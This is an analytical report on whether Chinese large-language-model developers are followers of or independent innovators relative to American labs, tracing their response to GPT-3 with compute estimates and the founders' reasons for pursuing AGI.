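# Chinese AI developers: followers of the American frontier or independent innovators?

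## What would it mean for Chinese labs to be followers or innovators?

China and the United States build nearly all of the world's most capable large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. The American models are ahead by "several months or more", Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*. A lag of months could have two different explanations. Chinese developers may be fast followers, who move quickly once an American company has shown that something works but would not have pursued it otherwise. Or they may be independent researchers who draw on the same published science as everyone else and reach similar results a little later because they have fewer chips.

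People in China were asking a version of this question at the end of 2022. That October, the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and in November the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Chinese commentators wondered why the breakthrough had not come from China, whose government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier.

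Whether Chinese labs are followers or innovators matters to the debate over whether companies that worry about the dangers of AI should build the most advanced models at all. Defenders of these companies often argue that less careful rivals, including Chinese ones, would build such models anyway. That argument is much weaker if Chinese progress depended heavily on what the companies demonstrated, because they would then have helped create the competition used to justify their work.

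### How developers make a large language model

Developers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. What it learns is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training starts with random values and adjusts them to make wrong predictions less likely. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

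The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it useful by showing it examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers use automatic checks to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer.

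Training compute is the total arithmetic that all this requires. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. It needs far fewer operations than its full size suggests, because only the parameters in use count.

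A developer can publish a model's weights or keep them private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Meinhardt and colleagues call a model open-weight if anyone may download, use and modify its weights. Few developers also release their training data and code, so outsiders can usually run and adapt an open-weight model but not rebuild it from scratch.

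### The Chinese developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models openly. Nine developers account for most of the history, and some of them keep their best models closed.

| Developer | What it is | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search company; a leading advocate of closed models until it opened some of its own in June 2025 | Ernie |
| BAAI | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute with government support | WuDao |
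| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud-computing company | Qwen |
| Huawei | Telecoms-equipment maker, also China's leading designer of AI chips | PanGu |
| ByteDance | The company behind TikTok | Doubao; Seedance for video |
| Zhipu | Spin-off from Tsinghua University, now trading as Z.ai | GLM |
| Moonshot | Start-up under the researcher Yang Zhilin | Kimi |
| MiniMax | Start-up | MiniMax |
| DeepSeek | Start-up that grew out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek-V and DeepSeek-R |

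In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas capable Chinese models come from dozens of companies with varied origins, including a food-delivery firm. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, at first provided all its funding, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Two years later, DeepSeek was seeking outside investors for a second funding round but then suspended it, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

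Many separate people make the decisions at Chinese labs, so an answer that fits one lab may not fit another. DeepSeek and Moonshot started in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, while Zhipu started in 2019. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, recalled that his laboratory was doing well in two other areas of AI at the time and dropped both for large models, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated transcript of a Beijing summit.

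### The safety-motivated labs and the Google-and-Meta baseline

Two of the three companies that Gul counts as the American frontier began with safety as a stated purpose. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, for the benefit of all humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe. The label "safety-motivated" refers to those founding aims, not to how well either company has kept to them.

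DeepMind is harder to place. Its founders started it in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and one of them, Shane Legg, spoke publicly about the dangers early on. By that test it belongs with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google bought it in 2014, before either of those existed, and its research has belonged to Google since then.

Whether Chinese labs are followers or innovators matters for judging what they owe to OpenAI and Anthropic. That depends on what would have happened without those two companies, with Google and Meta leading American AI. This scenario has two versions, depending on whether Google has DeepMind's work.

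*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study of how other developers came to match OpenAI's May 2020 language model GPT-3, gives some evidence of how far apart the two versions are. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, and Meta completed a deliberate replication after 23 months. The study concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but were held back because they had not seen how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with scale. Its best guess was that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have found GPT-3's capabilities, or the regularities behind them, about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

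If Google includes DeepMind, it therefore keeps the lab that was quickest to fill the gap. Without DeepMind, Google still has its own language research and the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. But it loses Gopher and the 2022 Chinchilla work on how to divide compute between parameters and data. Rethink Priorities estimates that this work cut the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent to roughly a third. The six-month figure is one researcher's judgement, and it concerns whichever developer would have come next, which might not have been Chinese.

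### Five routes of dependence

A Chinese lab can draw on American work by seeing that an approach works, reading published methods, using open weights or the outputs of rival models, getting chips, and hiring trained people.

Seeing something work changes what people will attempt and what investors will fund, even when it teaches them nothing technical. This demonstration effect is the hardest route to document because it leaves no trace in code, but those involved do describe it. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to the Chinese internet company Tencent, told the Beijing summit that pretraining is very hard, but that once someone has proved it can be done, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months. He said that people asked to explore a problem nobody has solved do not know where to start. The effect also occurs outside China. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's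 capabilities first among the things that sped up the development of similar models anywhere.

Published methods are the techniques described in papers and the software released with them. The most important example is the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017. By 2022 most of the insights behind GPT-3-like models were public, and developers who wanted to build such models were short of compute and experienced engineers rather than ideas.

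Labs can avoid the cost of pretraining by building on open weights. Meinhardt and colleagues note that after ChatGPT's release, many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Some used its weights and others only its architecture, so building on open models overlaps with borrowing published methods.

A developer can also learn from a closed model by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. This can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation depends on an existing model to learn from, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models, and Beijing rejects the accusations as baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up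 as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Chan takes the distillation campaigns seriously but thinks they do not fully explain Chinese progress.

Chips and people are the most tangible imports. According to figures Chan cites, the American company Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese suppliers held 41% by 2025. Researchers such as Yao bring experience from abroad, though Chinese labs do not always need such hires. Liang told his interviewer that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from overseas.

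These routes lead back to different companies. The baseline removes what OpenAI and Anthropic demonstrated and published, the outputs of their models and the researchers they trained. It keeps Google, which developed the transformer, Meta, which released Llama, and Nvidia, which makes most of the imported chips. A Chinese lab could therefore depend heavily on American work but only a little on the safety-motivated labs. The division is imperfect, because Meta released Llama three months after ChatGPT, and it is uncertain how far Meta would have gone without OpenAI's example.

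### What each hypothesis predicts

A lab can follow in one respect and lead in another. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, which OpenAI had already made famous. Yet its multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the part of the transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, began as a young researcher's own idea and took a team months to get working. It cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs. Zhipu looks more like the reverse if Tang's account is right, because it chose its direction early but pursued it with a network design from Google. Liang made a similar distinction when he said that the real gap between China and the United States is between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people speak of.

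The question can be framed as two testable hypotheses. The follower hypothesis is that Chinese labs would have built comparable models much later, or not at all, if American labs had not gone first. The innovator hypothesis is that they would have built them at about the same time, using their own ideas and published science. Either hypothesis can be true for one lab or technique and false for another.

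If Chinese labs are followers, their programmes should start soon after American demonstrations and change direction when the Americans do. If they are innovators, some of their programmes should come first, and any lag should depend more on compute than on American announcements. Release dates cannot easily separate the two. Lin Junyang, speaking at the Beijing summit as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, guessed that American compute exceeds Chinese by one to two orders of magnitude, and said that delivering existing products takes up most of his side's compute. A team with so little to spare can have an idea early and release it late. Start dates are better evidence, and they can sometimes be inferred. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so a large model released a fortnight after its American counterpart was already under way when the counterpart appeared. Publication dates also mislead.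 Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper by nine.

Followers should also cite OpenAI and Anthropic for their central ideas, while innovators would build on their own earlier papers and American researchers would begin to use their work. But closed labs publish little to cite, developers can learn from a demonstration without citing it, and a developer that distilled a rival's model against its terms has a strong reason not to disclose it. A shortage of references to OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that a lab is an innovator. Frequent references to Google and Meta are more informative, because that work would still exist in the baseline.

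A follower copies an existing design, as many Chinese companies did with Llama. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, thought this reasonable for anyone who wanted to sell a product quickly, but he judged Llama's structure two generations behind the international frontier in efficiency and had his team develop another. Similar designs are weak evidence of copying, because two teams with the same chips and textbooks will often make the same choices. An unusual choice that no American lab had published is better evidence of independent work.

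That leaves results that appear first in China. Followers should produce cheaper or better versions of known things, while innovators should sometimes produce things with no public precedent, which others then adopt. Precedence is hard to establish because an American lab may have had the same result for a year and told nobody. Tang warned the summit that China's success with open models can make it look stronger than it is, because most American models are closed. This secrecy matters a great deal when judging who is ahead, but less when judging originality, because a lab can't follow work that has been neither published nor leaked.

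Some firsts also matter more than others. Yao thought that once a new paradigm emerges, Chinese teams can do better locally with very few chips, and that whether they can lead one "may be the core issue". By that standard, inventing a more efficient attention mechanism counts for less than being first to show that a new way of training models works.

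## Did GPT-3 start China's large-model programmes?

### Chinese AI before GPT-3

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, China already had a national AI strategy that was almost three years old. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Accounts of the plan's origins usually give a large role to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The match against Lee is the more plausible influence, because officials are unlikely to have written a national strategy in the two months after Ke's defeat. If AlphaGo mattered as much as these accounts suggest, an early foreign demonstration of AI did help prompt the plan, but it came from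 a Google subsidiary rather than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The plan was written too early to include large language models, but the government was also changing how it paid for research. It had usually given out grants through a national science foundation. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, describe a move towards "big science", in which state-sponsored laboratories bring together researchers, money and computing power. Zhejiang Lab opened in September 2017, Peng Cheng Lab in March 2018 and BAAI in November 2018. All three later helped build very large models.

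Chinese companies were already working on language models, and they were following Google. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a model trained to guess hidden tokens in a sentence from the words on both sides. In Chinese text BERT treated each character as a token, although many words and names have several characters. If training hides only the middle character of Harbin's three-character name, a model can restore it from the other two without learning anything about the city.

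Baidu trained ERNIE 1.0, from April 2019, to recover hidden phrases and names as well as single characters. When all of "Harbin" was hidden, the model had to infer it from context, such as a statement that the city is the capital of Heilongjiang province. ERNIE kept the network design of Google's BERT and beat BERT on five Chinese-language tasks. Its name refers to BERT, since Ernie is Bert's companion on Sesame Street. The same year, researchers at Tsinghua University extended BERT by adding outside knowledge during training, and also called their model ERNIE. So before GPT-3 existed, Chinese labs could already follow an American advance within about six months and add something useful of their own.

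### What GPT-3 showed

Developers usually adapted a model like BERT to each task by training it further on labelled examples. GPT-3 often did not need this step. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, and GPT-3 would translate it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or zero-shot learning if the prompt contains only an instruction.

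GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 11 billion in the largest version of Google's T5, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a report on one of the first Chinese models of GPT-3's size, says that T5, Meta's RoBERTa and OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 had already suggested that models improve steadily as developers add data and parameters. The report calls GPT-3 revolutionary because developers would no longer have to label many examples and retrain a model for every new task.

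Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, described a similar reaction in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. He recalled that OpenAI's first GPT model drew little attention in 2018, and that people discussed GPT-2 less in China than abroad, where some dismissed it as brute force. GPT-3 made people "sit up and take notice". His team had been working on dialogue and question answering with traditional methods, which analysed a sentence in a long series of steps, such as identifying its structure, nouns and verbs. GPT-3 needed none of these steps and often gave much better answers. The team concluded that it might be the field's next paradigm.

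Zhang was speaking years later, as the head of a company that had committed to this approach, so he may remember the contrast between GPT-2 and GPT-3 as clearer than it was at the time. The contrast is still informative. OpenAI had published GPT-2's design in 2019, and eventually its weights, and GPT-3 used nearly the same design at more than 100 times the size. In May 2020, then, Chinese researchers mainly learned how much a known method could do if somebody spent enough on it.

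Chinese developers who wanted a Chinese equivalent of GPT-3 had to build one. About 93% of GPT-3's training text was English, and OpenAI kept the weights private and did not offer paid access in China. Ding and Xiao found that this made Chinese commentators anxious about being shut out.

### The Chinese response

The first attempt appeared within seven months of GPT-3. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *CPM*, presented a Chinese model built like the GPT series, which they said they made because GPT-3's training text was mostly English and its weights were private. Working at Tsinghua and BAAI, they ran 64 Nvidia V100 chips for two weeks. Their largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about 67 times as many. Even at this scale, accuracy seemed to jump suddenly with size. In a zero-shot test of sorting news headlines by topic, it was 63% for a model with 109 million parameters,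 62% at 334 million and 70% at 2.6 billion. DeepMind, which had far more chips, finished training Gopher in the month *CPM* appeared.

CPM became part of a larger BAAI project called Wu Dao, or "enlightenment". The project was led by Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu and co-authored the CPM report. Tang told the podcaster Craig Smith, in an interview transcribed in *Wudao 2.0* (2022), that in 2018 he had thought of training a model on all the world's data. The project officially began around the start of October, evidently in 2020, because BAAI presented the first results in March 2021. These were four models, including CPM, built by more than 100 scientists. DeepLearning.AI's *Large Language Models for Chinese* introduced them as competition for GPT-3, although the largest language model among them had 11.3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

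The models then grew very quickly. By March 2021, Alibaba and Tsinghua had built M6, a mixture-of-experts model for text and images with 100 billion parameters. In April, Huawei passed GPT-3's size with PanGu-α, which it built with Peng Cheng Lab, Peking University and Recurrent AI, a start-up that Yang Zhilin had co-founded before Moonshot. BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June, and Alibaba expanded M6 to 10 trillion in October.

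Baidu meanwhile enlarged its ERNIE series. An English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, in July 2021, and the much larger ERNIE 3.0 Titan followed in December. Inspur, a server manufacturer, released Yuan 1.0 in October 2021. Tsinghua and Zhipu announced GLM-130B in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT.

| Date | Model | Developers | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips |
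|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Cluster of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Dec 2020 | CPM | Tsinghua, BAAI | 2.6 billion | 63 billion | 1 × 10²¹ | 64 Nvidia V100 |
| Mar 2021 | M6 | Alibaba, Tsinghua | 100 billion (MoE) | Unknown | Unknown | 128 Nvidia A100 |
| Apr 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | About 40 billion (uncertain) | 5 × 10²² | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 |
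| Jun 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI and partners | 1.75 trillion (MoE) | Unknown | Unknown | Sunway supercomputer |
| Jul 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 10 billion | 375 billion | 2 × 10²² | 384 Nvidia V100 |
| Oct 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 2,128 GPUs |
| Dec 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | Unknown | 3.1 × 10²³ | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 |
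| Aug 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua, Zhipu | 130 billion | Over 400 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 768 Nvidia A100 |

The figures for CPM, PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B come mainly from their developers. Those for M6 and the two ERNIE models come from Ding and Xiao, who surveyed 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed researchers at leading labs. Some of the survey's compute figures are wrong. Its table lists about a seventh of the compute that its text implies for Titan, and its figure for ERNIE 3.0 is nearly 10,000 times too low for the model's size and data. It also lists 96 chips for GLM-130B, which was trained on 96 servers with eight chips each. Estimating compute as six times parameters times tokens avoids most of these problems. Titan's compute figure is based on Baidu's estimate that training would take 28 days on 2,048 V100 chips.

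The Chinese teams could not take their training text from OpenAI. CPM's developers had 100 gigabytes. Huawei's team collected nearly 80 terabytes and cut it to 1.1 terabytes, partly by training a program to score the quality of documents, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. At Inspur, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, filtered more than 800 terabytes of web pages down to 5 terabytes, then the largest high-quality Chinese collection they knew of. Huawei and Inspur also removed documents with politically or otherwise sensitive words, using lists of 724 words at Huawei and 9,759 at Inspur.

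### Why parameter counts misled

By parameters alone, Chinese developers overtook OpenAI in 11 months. Ding and Xiao used parameter counts as a rough guide to performance, because models tend to improve predictably with scale. But a larger model is better only if its developers also train it on enough text, and PanGu-α's probably did not. With about 40 billion training tokens, its training compute was

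6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10²² operations,

compared with 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. PanGu-α had 18% more parameters but about a sixth of the compute.

Zeng and colleagues called their models "under-trained" because the error was still falling when they stopped. Midway through training the largest one, they had moved half of its chips to other experiments. They ran few-shot tests only on the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the full model compared with GPT-3. The following week Clark (2021), a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out in his newsletter that Huawei's team had used far fewer tokens than OpenAI. Alibaba also stopped early, training its 27-billion-parameter model PLUG for 35 of a planned 120 days.

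The figure of 40 billion tokens is somewhat uncertain. It comes from the PanGu-α team's graph of its training, and Ding and Xiao accept it, but the training steps and batch sizes the team listed multiply to about 409 billion tokens. That would give PanGu-α more compute than GPT-3. The lower figure fits better with what Clark wrote at the time, and the listed steps may describe a longer run the team had planned.

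Parameter counts are even more misleading for mixture-of-experts models. The 10-trillion-parameter version of M6 had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3. If Ding and Xiao's estimate is right, Alibaba trained it with about one fifty-seventh of GPT-3's compute, on 512 V100 chips in ten days.

Wu Dao 2.0, which attracted the most attention, was a series of separate models released by BAAI, including a language model, an image generator and Alibaba and Tsinghua's M6. English-language reports described it as a single system that could do everything from writing to protein folding, and called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao considered it overhyped. No paper clearly describes the model with 1.75 trillion parameters. CPM-2, the language model in the series that researchers documented, had 11 billion parameters in its dense version and 198 billion as a mixture of experts.

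Tang told Smith that his team had never compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 because they could not get access to GPT-3. He also said that they had started training a model with 100 trillion parameters just to prove that they could run one, and had stopped long before training was complete. In Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0*, based on an interview with Tang and a doctoral student, the interviewers wrote that the number of parameters was "not a success by itself" and pointed to the engineering behind it. That engineering was a real contribution because the Wu Dao team published FastMoE, which let other researchers train mixture-of-experts models on ordinary GPUs. Google's software for training such models depended on Google's own chips. Less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL-E, the image generator CogView also scored better than DALL-E on a standard test.

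Yuan 1.0 came 17 months after GPT-3 and was the first Chinese model to come close to it in training compute. Inspur's researchers reported using about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than OpenAI had. They saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results during training instead of storing them. Their figure apparently includes this extra work, which raises the multiplier in the formula from about 6 to about 8. Excluding it, the total is about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, a little less than GPT-3's. Titan matched GPT-3's compute two months after Yuan 1.0.

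GLM-130B has the best claim to have matched GPT-3 in ability, and it had fewer parameters. Ding and Xiao write that by then DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown that more training data might matter as much as a larger model, and that competition to build larger models had subsided. AMiner's *GLM-130B* reports that the model was trained on more than 400 billion tokens and predicted the last word of English passages with 80.2% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for GPT-3. Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* reports a lead of only 0.9% over GPT-3 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. These are the developers' own comparisons, but Rethink Priorities also judged GLM-130B probably better than GPT-3. It came out 26 months after GPT-3 and three months after Meta's replication, so Chinese researchers were only slightly slower than Meta to match GPT-3.

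They also did not copy GPT-3's design. GPT-3 always predicts the next token, whereas GLM-130B learned mainly by filling in hidden stretches of text, one token at a time. Tang explained that this method, which his group published in 2021, was meant to combine BERT's strength in understanding text with GPT-3's strength in generating it.

### GPT-3 and the other possible causes

Tang planned Wu Dao in three stages. His team would first "follow GPT-3 and follow DALL-E", then build something comparable with OpenAI's models, and finally build the best. He started the project about four months after GPT-3 came out, so both the timing and his own words support the follower hypothesis. His claim to have had the idea in 2018 is evidence against it. He may have wanted to train an enormous model for years before GPT-3's success made it easy to justify, though he did not say so.

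Ben Cottier's Rethink Priorities study looked at the spread of GPT-3-like models more systematically, examining nine language models in detail, including GPT-3. To count as GPT-3-like, a model had to be dense, predict text in order and have taken at least 10²³ operations to train, a threshold that excludes PanGu-α if the lower token count is right. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August 2022, and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

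Cottier then ranked the factors that had made such models easier or more likely to build. He put publicity about GPT-3 first, sponsored computing power second, and free software for large-scale training third. Among the obstacles, he ranked lack of computing power above lack of expertise, and he thought scarce data had mattered little.

Cottier acknowledges that his ranking is a judgement. He generalised from a few cases in one field, and many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. His findings about GPT-3's influence on decisions also concern Google and DeepMind more than Chinese labs. Still, the ranking fits what the Chinese developers wrote and said, and the sponsorship he ranked second is easy to find in China. Peng Cheng Lab supplied computing power for Titan, and Zhipu paid for GLM-130B's. If someone else would soon have made the same discovery,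 as Cottier estimated, GPT-3 brought the Chinese programmes forward more than it made them possible.

Google's work is the strongest alternative to GPT-3 as an explanation. In January 2021 Google published the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Wu Dao 2.0 was slightly larger, at 1.75 trillion, which suggests that BAAI had Google's record in mind. Wu and colleagues divided the large models of 2021 into two families. GPT-3 and PanGu-α were dense, and their developers used them for few-shot learning. The Switch Transformer, Wu Dao and M6 were mixtures of experts, and developers still had to fine-tune them for each task, as with BERT. Wu and colleagues knew of no mixture-of-experts model that had been tried on few-shot learning, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous.

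CPM-2 also fits the Google family. *CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) cites Google's multilingual mT5, along with training software from Nvidia and Microsoft, and the model outperformed mT5 on many tasks. China's trillion-parameter models therefore probably drew more on Google's work than on OpenAI's, and Chinese labs could have built them in the Google-and-Meta baseline.

But the Switch Transformer came too late to have started the programmes. By then, CPM had appeared and Wu Dao had been running for about three months. Tang said that his team had working mixture-of-experts code before Google published its own, but lost the chance to publish first. If so, the team independently implemented an idea that Google researchers had proposed for language models in 2017.

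State funding explains the scale of the response better than its timing. The laboratories set up after the 2017 plan were roughly two years old when GPT-3 came out, and none had produced a very large language model. BAAI started Wu Dao within months of that. The laboratories did give universities and companies a way to pool resources. This mattered because, as Cottier believed with 85% confidence, no university, small company or state laboratory anywhere had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model without the help of a well-funded company.

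Huawei had its own reason to train a very large model. The US government had restricted its access to American technology in 2019, and a model larger than GPT-3 was good publicity for its Ascend chips and MindSpore software. Zeng and colleagues devote much of their report to how they split the model across 2,048 chips, and very little to testing the full-size version. Clark labelled the choice of Huawei processors "chiplomacy". If the main aim was to show that the chips could handle a model of this size, that would also explain why the team was willing to leave the model under-trained.

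Even so, Huawei's chips could have trained many kinds of model. Zeng and colleagues write that they chose the kind they did because of GPT-3 and their own early experiments. Few other Chinese developers had chips to promote. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's survey were explicitly trained without Nvidia GPUs. Inspur, however, may have hoped Yuan 1.0 would help it sell servers.

Developers outside China reacted to GPT-3 in much the same way. The South Korean internet company Naver announced a Korean-language model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced one with 178 billion that August. Neither company had the support of Beijing's AI plan or Huawei's chips to promote. But both had seen GPT-3, as had the teams that built CPM and PanGu-α, so GPT-3 is the most likely trigger for the dense language models that Chinese labs began to build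 in late 2020.

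## Why did Chinese start-ups make AGI their goal?

OpenAI saw GPT-3 as a step towards AGI. Huawei and Inspur followed with large models of their own, but Huawei had chips to promote and Inspur had servers to sell. Within a few years, though, several of China's leading start-ups had adopted AGI as a goal. The goal matters because a company that wants AGI will keep paying for better models when one that only wants a useful product might stop.

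### Who named AGI, and when

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either human-level AI or AI with many uses, so early mentions can be ambiguous. Zhu Songchun meant human-level AI when he founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with state backing in September 2020. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes BIGAI as "unique among Chinese AI labs" in openly making AGI its only mission.

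BAAI, a different Beijing institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, 17 months before ChatGPT was released. At the announcement, its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that big models and big computers were the way to AGI.

Zhipu now claims an even earlier start. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in the interview that Geopolitechs translated that AGI had been the goal "from the first day" of the company, which was founded in 2019. This is hard to confirm, because what the founders said and built before 2020 gives little sign of such a goal. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua group that analysed scientific literature, and Zhang himself says his team turned to large models when GPT-3 came out. CSET evidently did not think Zhipu was openly devoted to AGI alone. The founders may well have had some version of the goal in mind, since Zhang also said that AGI has no authoritative definition and that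 Zhipu uses its own.

MiniMax is a clearer case of a start-up that bet on general-purpose models before ChatGPT. Yan Junjie left the image-recognition company SenseTime to found it in December 2021. Most of the others were founded in early 2023.

| Start-up | Started | Founder and earlier career | Frontier training since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2019 | Tang Jie, Tsinghua University | Continues |
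| MiniMax | December 2021 | Yan Junjie, SenseTime | Continues |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Yang Zhilin, Carnegie Mellon University, Google and Meta | Continues |
| 01.AI | March 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee, Apple, Microsoft and Google | Stopped by early 2025 |
| Baichuan | April 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, the search company Sogou | Turned to medical AI |
| StepFun | April 2023 | Jiang Daxin, Microsoft | Continues |
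| DeepSeek | April 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, the hedge fund High-Flyer | Continues |

Some founders openly took OpenAI as their example. In February 2023 Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the food-delivery company Meituan, offered $50 million of his own money to build "China's OpenAI". But Yang said a year later that he did not want Moonshot to be "China's" anything, and did not necessarily want it to be OpenAI either.

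### What ChatGPT changed

Yang was already looking for colleagues and ideas when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made it easier to find people and money. One night in the United States he worked out that he would have to raise at least $100 million within a few months, a sum so large that he told few people about it. He later thought that he had had about a month to do it, because investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT in December or January, and April would have been too late. Moonshot went on to raise nearly 2 billion yuan (about $280 million) in 2023.

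Liang needed outside money much less. In a May 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), he said his hedge fund had gone from one graphics chip to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually about 10,000. It bought most of these for a cluster that it began in 2021, when, he said, most people could not understand the investment. He said he had been interested in AI since well before OpenAI's success. For insiders, he said, the great shock was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived research on neural networks in 2012, and GPT-3 then made it clear that progress needed a lot of computing power. Even so, he began hiring for what became DeepSeek only at the end of 2022, as ChatGPT took off. Since Liang waited until then despite having the chips, the money and a long-standing interest, ChatGPT probably determined the timing for most of the other founders too.

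ChatGPT also put pressure on established companies. Baidu already knew how to train a large language model, and had built one larger than GPT-3 by December 2021, but it had no public chatbot comparable to ChatGPT. It learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted to talk to such a model. Its staff worked through the Lunar New Year holiday to prepare a chatbot, and on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot. He showed recorded demonstrations instead of using it live and admitted that it was not perfect. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

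Yet ChatGPT also discouraged some Chinese investors and large technology companies. In the 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang recalled that they thought the gap was too big and chose to work on applications. There was plenty of money for a Chinese ChatGPT, but when Liang looked for funding in 2023, venture capitalists wanted a product and a way to sell their stake. That made it hard to finance a company that put research first.

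Founders could still make a business case for AGI by arguing that specialising was riskier. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave* (Bit Wise, 2024) translated a panel discussion held in Beijing that March. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, argued there that China still had many opportunities in applications. BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang replied that this time might be different, because the goal was now AGI and some companies went bankrupt each time OpenAI added a feature. Yang had made the same point about firms whose customer-service systems became obsolete because of general models.

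### Liang Wenfeng's three explanations

Liang has explained DeepSeek's goal at length three times, to the journalist Lily Yu in 2023 and 2024 and to investors in 2026. In 2023 he told Yu, "We're going to do AGI," and gave curiosity as the reason. He wanted to test the idea that human thought is essentially a process of language. If it is, humanlike intelligence might emerge from a language model. He said he probably could not find a commercial reason for the work, and pointed out that OpenAI's first backers had not thought about returns either.

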